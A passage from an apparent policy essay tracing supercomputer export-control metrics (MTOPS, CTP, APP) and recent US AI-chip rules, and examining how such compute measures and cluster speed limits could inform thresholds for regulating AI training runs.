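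AI thresholds could come under similar pressure, and Erben and colleagues already want the EU to raise its threshold. If a threshold rises to keep the number of regulated models manageable, it follows the frontier, and a model will fall outside the law as others overtake it, even though it is no less dangerous than before.

### Clusters of ordinary computers

The formula gave no credit for local networks, so a buyer could import uncontrolled computers one at a time and link them into a cluster after delivery. GAO found that by 1999 people had used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the control level the President set the following year. GAO called the export control system ineffective because it controlled individual machines.

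Controls also encouraged researchers to look for alternatives. Goodman and colleagues describe how India's weather bureau installed a Cray supercomputer in 1986 under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. Frustrated by the cost and the conditions, Indian researchers built parallel computers from commercial chips. One of their machines, the Param 8600, had 64 processors and a peak speed of 1.5 billion operations a second.

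American officials disagreed about how useful clusters were. The State Department told GAO that clustering had made powerful computers impossible to control. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that a cluster does not provide capabilities comparable to a single powerful machine's. Both could be right for different tasks, because a job made of many independent calculations runs well on a cluster, while one whose processors must constantly exchange data may run badly. Clusters also took more work to run, because their owners had to schedule jobs and move data without the software that a manufacturer would supply.

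An advisory committee considered three replacements for MTOPS: counting processors, measuring power use, and running the standard Linpack benchmark. None solved the clustering problem. A benchmark would have measured real performance, but the result depended on the operating system, and industry representatives warned that designers could get around any test. Other experts suggested controlling any computer fast enough for the list of the world's 500 most powerful. That would have updated the control threshold automatically, but it would still have missed computers that buyers linked after delivery.

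### Adjusted Peak Performance

In April 2006 the United States replaced composite theoretical performance (CTP) with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls, had agreed on in December 2005. GAO had called MTOPS outdated more than five years earlier. One cause of the delay was a 1998 act of Congress that referred to CTP by name. The Commerce Department said in 2002 that replacing the measure would require a change in the law.

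The new formula is

APP = W1 × R1 + W2 × R2 + … + Wn × Rn

R is the peak rate at which a processor adds and multiplies numbers of 64 bits or more. W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which has built-in instructions for working on long lists of numbers at once, and 0.3 for any other processor. APP is measured in weighted teraflops, or trillions of weighted operations per second, and the control level was 0.75.

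The Bureau of Industry and Security chose the weights from tests of military and scientific applications, and described 0.3 as a rough approximation of how other processors performed compared with vector processors. It also stopped counting arithmetic on short numbers, because cheap processors had gained multimedia features that did a lot of it, which inflated their CTP ratings by as much as a factor of two.

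Worked examples in Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) show how much the rating depends on the type of machine. The last row applies the guide's rule for ordinary networks to a cluster with as many processors as the Cray XT3:

| Machine | Processors | Raw speed (teraflops) | APP (weighted teraflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cray X1E, vector processors | 1,024 | 18.5 | 16.6 |
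| Cray XT3, special network | 4,096 | 21.3 | 6.39 |
| Ethernet cluster, four processors per computer | 4,096 | 21.3 | 0.006 |

The XT3 and the cluster have equally fast processors, but the XT3's rating is 1,024 times higher. Under the guide, exporters add up processors only if a specially designed network joins them. A cluster on a standard network, such as Ethernet or InfiniBand, gets the rating of its single fastest computer. Most large AI clusters now use one of those two networks, so under this rule one with 100,000 chips would rate no higher than one of its servers.

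Replacing CTP with APP made ratings much easier to calculate. Under CTP, exporters sometimes needed confidential details of a computer's design, and even experts disagreed about the right answer. APP usually needs only a manufacturer's published figures and one multiplication. According to the guide, the measure was meant to be easy to complete, independent of software and open to government audit. California's criteria for reviewing its AI threshold are very similar and include simplicity and outside verification.

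The new formula, APP, no longer adjusted gradually for the quality of the links or the number of processors. This made little difference for the largest machines. With fast links, CTP would have rated 4,096 equal processors at 31% of their raw speed, almost the same as APP's 30%. The change mattered more for smaller machines. In the earlier example, CTP gave 64 processors between 35% and 75%, depending on their connections, while APP gives them either 30% or the rating of a single computer.

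Ordinary clusters were left out deliberately. The Bureau noted that Chinese clusters built from standard parts were already on the list of the 500 fastest computers, so controlling such machines would have achieved little. APP therefore measured only the power of machines that a government could still hope to keep from other countries.

### From computers to chips

APP is a poor guide to AI hardware because it ignores operations on 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, which make up most of an AI chip's work. When the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022, it used two other conditions. A chip needed a licence if its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition was meant to cover chips that work well in large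 groups.

Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, so Nvidia made the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but slower links, at 400 gigabytes a second. It later slowed the H100's links to make the H800. Both new chips could be sold in China without a licence. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s and arranged the work to avoid tensor parallelism, the method that most needs fast links.

In October 2023 the government removed the link condition. The main measure became total processing performance (TPP):

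TPP = 2 × M × b

In the formula for TPP, M is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can do per second, b is the length of the numbers in bits, and the 2 counts the two operations in each step. The strictest category covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a manufacturer could divide one powerful chip into several smaller ones and leave the buyer to join them. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 8 and falls in the strictest category, while a chip with the same TPP and twice the area has a density of 4 and falls in a lighter one.

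Within two years, regulators were again using measures of data movement. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with much less arithmetic capacity but with fast memory and links, which are useful for running a model to answer users. In April 2025 the US government began requiring licences for the H20 and for chips that matched its memory or link speed, then said in July that it would grant them. A January 2026 rule allows officials to consider sales to China case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

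TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes, so a chip that runs twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit gets the same TPP either way. A training threshold could weight operations the same way, since developers know which number formats they use. But it would count an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one, and in DeepSeek's comparison an 8-bit operation was worth at least about four-fifths as much. The old CTP adjustment, which counts an 8-bit operation as 83% of a 16-bit one, would have been closer.

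The chip rules have the same weakness as the old computer rules. Ansari points out in the hardware survey that their success depends on preventing buyers from combining many weaker chips. The controls provide no way to do this.

### Speed limits for whole clusters

Besides its threshold for models, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required reports on any cluster in a single data centre that had a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second and linked its machines at more than 100 gigabits a second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 chips of 10^15 FLOP/s each. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days.

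The order set a pass-or-fail condition on link speed, so applying it required no estimate of efficiency. But a company could have stayed under the limit by splitting its chips between two sites and training with a method such as DiLoCo, which needs little communication and, with only two sites, wastes little computation. The order's separate threshold for models would still have applied to the resulting model, because it counted operations wherever they took place.

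Several proposals for international agreements would limit speed without any condition on links. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare limits from Andrea Miotti and colleagues, Anthony Aguirre, and Aaron Scher and colleagues. The numbers of chips in brackets assume 10^15 FLOP/s each:

| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above | Ban above |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 chips) | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 chips) |
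| Aguirre | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 chips) | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 chips) |
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100 chips | No speed limit |

Miotti's group and Aguirre would also ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP. A speed limit determines how soon anyone could break that ban. A machine running continuously at 10^20 FLOP/s would reach 10^27 FLOP in 116 days, while one at 10^19 FLOP/s would need more than three years. These estimates are cautious because they assume peak speed, and actual training is well below that.

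Goodman's lower limit applies here too, since a rule is of little use if inspectors can't find the machines it covers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can usually find a facility with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s if nobody is hiding it, because it needs large and distinctive cooling equipment. A facility with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and looks like any other small commercial load. The ban at 10^19 FLOP/s is therefore close to the minimum that outsiders can detect, and the licensing limit at 10^17 is far below it. Tracking chips from the factory would help inspectors find new chips but not those already sold.

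### Why a machine's rating does not suit a model

Export officials had to guess at efficiency because they rated a machine before anyone had used it. A training threshold applies to a particular run, and the developer can measure how much arithmetic the chips performed. For the 90-day run on 30,000 chips described earlier, both CTP with fast links and APP's weight of 0.3 would count about 30% of capacity, or 7 × 10^25 operations. The result would be the same whether the real utilisation was 20% or 60%, although the run would perform three times as many operations at 60%.

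Applying such a discount to the operations actually performed would be worse, because that count already excludes the time chips spend waiting, and the law would subtract it twice. The 9.3 × 10^25 operations that the run performs at 40% utilisation would shrink to 2.8 × 10^25, and a run would need to perform more than 3 × 10^26 operations to cross California's threshold.

A correction for training would need to remove redundant work rather than waiting time, and neither CTP nor APP tried to separate the two. The correction would have to depend on the batch size, the critical batch size for that model, and how often distant sites exchanged results. Developers could supply these figures, but an inspector would find most of them hard to check. A developer close to the threshold would also gain from overstating its redundant work, much as Nvidia gained from slowing the links between its chips.

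The Commission's exclusion of recomputed activations is a more workable correction. It leaves out an identifiable type of arithmetic that does not affect the finished model, so nobody has to estimate the whole machine's efficiency.
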